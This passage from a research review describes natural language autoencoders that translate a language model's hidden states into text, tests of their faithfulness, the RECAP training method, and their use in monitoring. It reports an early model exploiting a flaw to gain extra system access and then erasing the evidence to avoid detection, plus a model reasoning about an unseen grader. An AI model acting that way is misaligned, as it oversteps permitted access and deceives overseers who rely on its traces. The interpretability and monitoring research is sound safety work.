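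This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit concerned the reason for the answer rather than the answer itself. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also offer a weaker interpretation, in which the added vector works like an instruction that even numbers are penalised. This could change the answer even if the original description were wrong about why the model had chosen an even number. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn sentences into vectors that the model uses, but it does not establish whether the verbaliser's sentences are true of the original state.

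Checks by other methods, such as searching the training data, avoid this problem. Such a search made the account of the Russian replies convincing, and attribution graphs did the same for the rigged tool. Šekrst and Geld object that these checks are hardest to get where they matter most, because nobody has an independent record of a production model's hidden goals. This limits what a description can prove, but investigators can still use it to decide where to look.

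Training can also reduce the number of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser information from several layers and earlier positions, then used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final phase. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since a vague claim is rarely false. Longer training on reconstruction alone had mixed effects. Reconstruction improved, but descriptions became worse at mentioning the mathematical techniques a model might be using and at revealing when a text was written, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description.

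### Making the model easier to read

Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the verbaliser. The method, RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers during training, which have to predict chosen facts from a middle-layer state. The model and the classifiers together minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

where the first term is the usual error in predicting text, the second is the classifiers' error, and $w$ sets how much the second one counts. This pushes the model to store the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Anyone can then use a new probe to check what the verbaliser claims about them.

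Dingeto tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial stories in which he knew every fact, and they developed private codes in all five runs. The reconstructor relied on certain false wordings that mostly had little effect on a separately trained reconstructor given the same descriptions. With RECAP, the codes disappeared and the verbaliser described the chosen facts almost perfectly. On larger models, however, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and Denamganaï found that paraphrasing did little harm. Private codes are therefore possible with standard training, but the released autoencoders show little sign of them.

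In Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, the facts were whether particular words had occurred in the recent text. With RECAP, 44 percent of the words that a new verbaliser named had occurred, compared with 6 percent without it. A probe was much more reliable than the verbaliser. It ranked a true claim about these words above a false one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without RECAP. For 64 chosen words, any loss in text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

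RECAP's main limit is that researchers have to choose the facts in advance, and it did not help with words they hadn't chosen. They can't label examples of a hidden goal they don't know about. The model can also store a fact in readable form without using it. When Dingeto altered the stored facts, the model's behaviour barely changed. RECAP can therefore make a description checkable, but it can't show that the description gives the reason for an answer.

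### How Anthropic uses these tools

Anthropic now uses natural language autoencoders to investigate new models. Bazzani and Mossing describe two cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to gain more access to a computer system, then removed the evidence, and the descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

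In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have taken unwanted actions against real people and systems, and investigators need to find out what led to those actions.

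According to Lindsey, the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly. Natural language autoencoders are poorly suited to be the main monitor. They generate hundreds of tokens for every hidden state, which Anthropic described in May 2026 as impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training, and many of the details are false. A monitor can usefully flag suspicious behaviour for further investigation even if many of its details are wrong, but to rule out bad intentions it must also not miss anything important.

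### Separating the state from the text

A test of faithfulness has to change what the model represents while leaving the text the same. For example, when a model computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, researchers could replace the intermediate 21 with 22 inside the model and confirm that its answer changes from 49 to 51. A faithful verbaliser should then include 22 in its description of a state after the edit. If the description includes 21 instead, the verbaliser has probably computed 4 + 17 from the text.

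A verbaliser that names the right number may still be unable to describe what the model does with it. The rigged tool is a better test case for this, because both 491 and 492 are present and the description has to identify which one determines the reply. Researchers could write a rival description that differs only in this claim, then alter each number separately to see which description predicts the result. They would need many cases, including some where the model does follow the tool, so that a verbaliser couldn't succeed by always giving the more plausible account.

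To test for hidden motives, researchers could train several copies of a model to behave the same way for different reasons, then check that the copies act differently in situations where their motives conflict. They should make the verbaliser from a copy that hasn't learned any of the motives, so that it can't recall them from its own weights. The results on secret words suggest that a verbaliser trained on the original model can work on lightly fine-tuned copies. If it identified the right motive from states recorded while the copies were behaving identically, it would be getting information from those states that neither the text nor its own training could supply.
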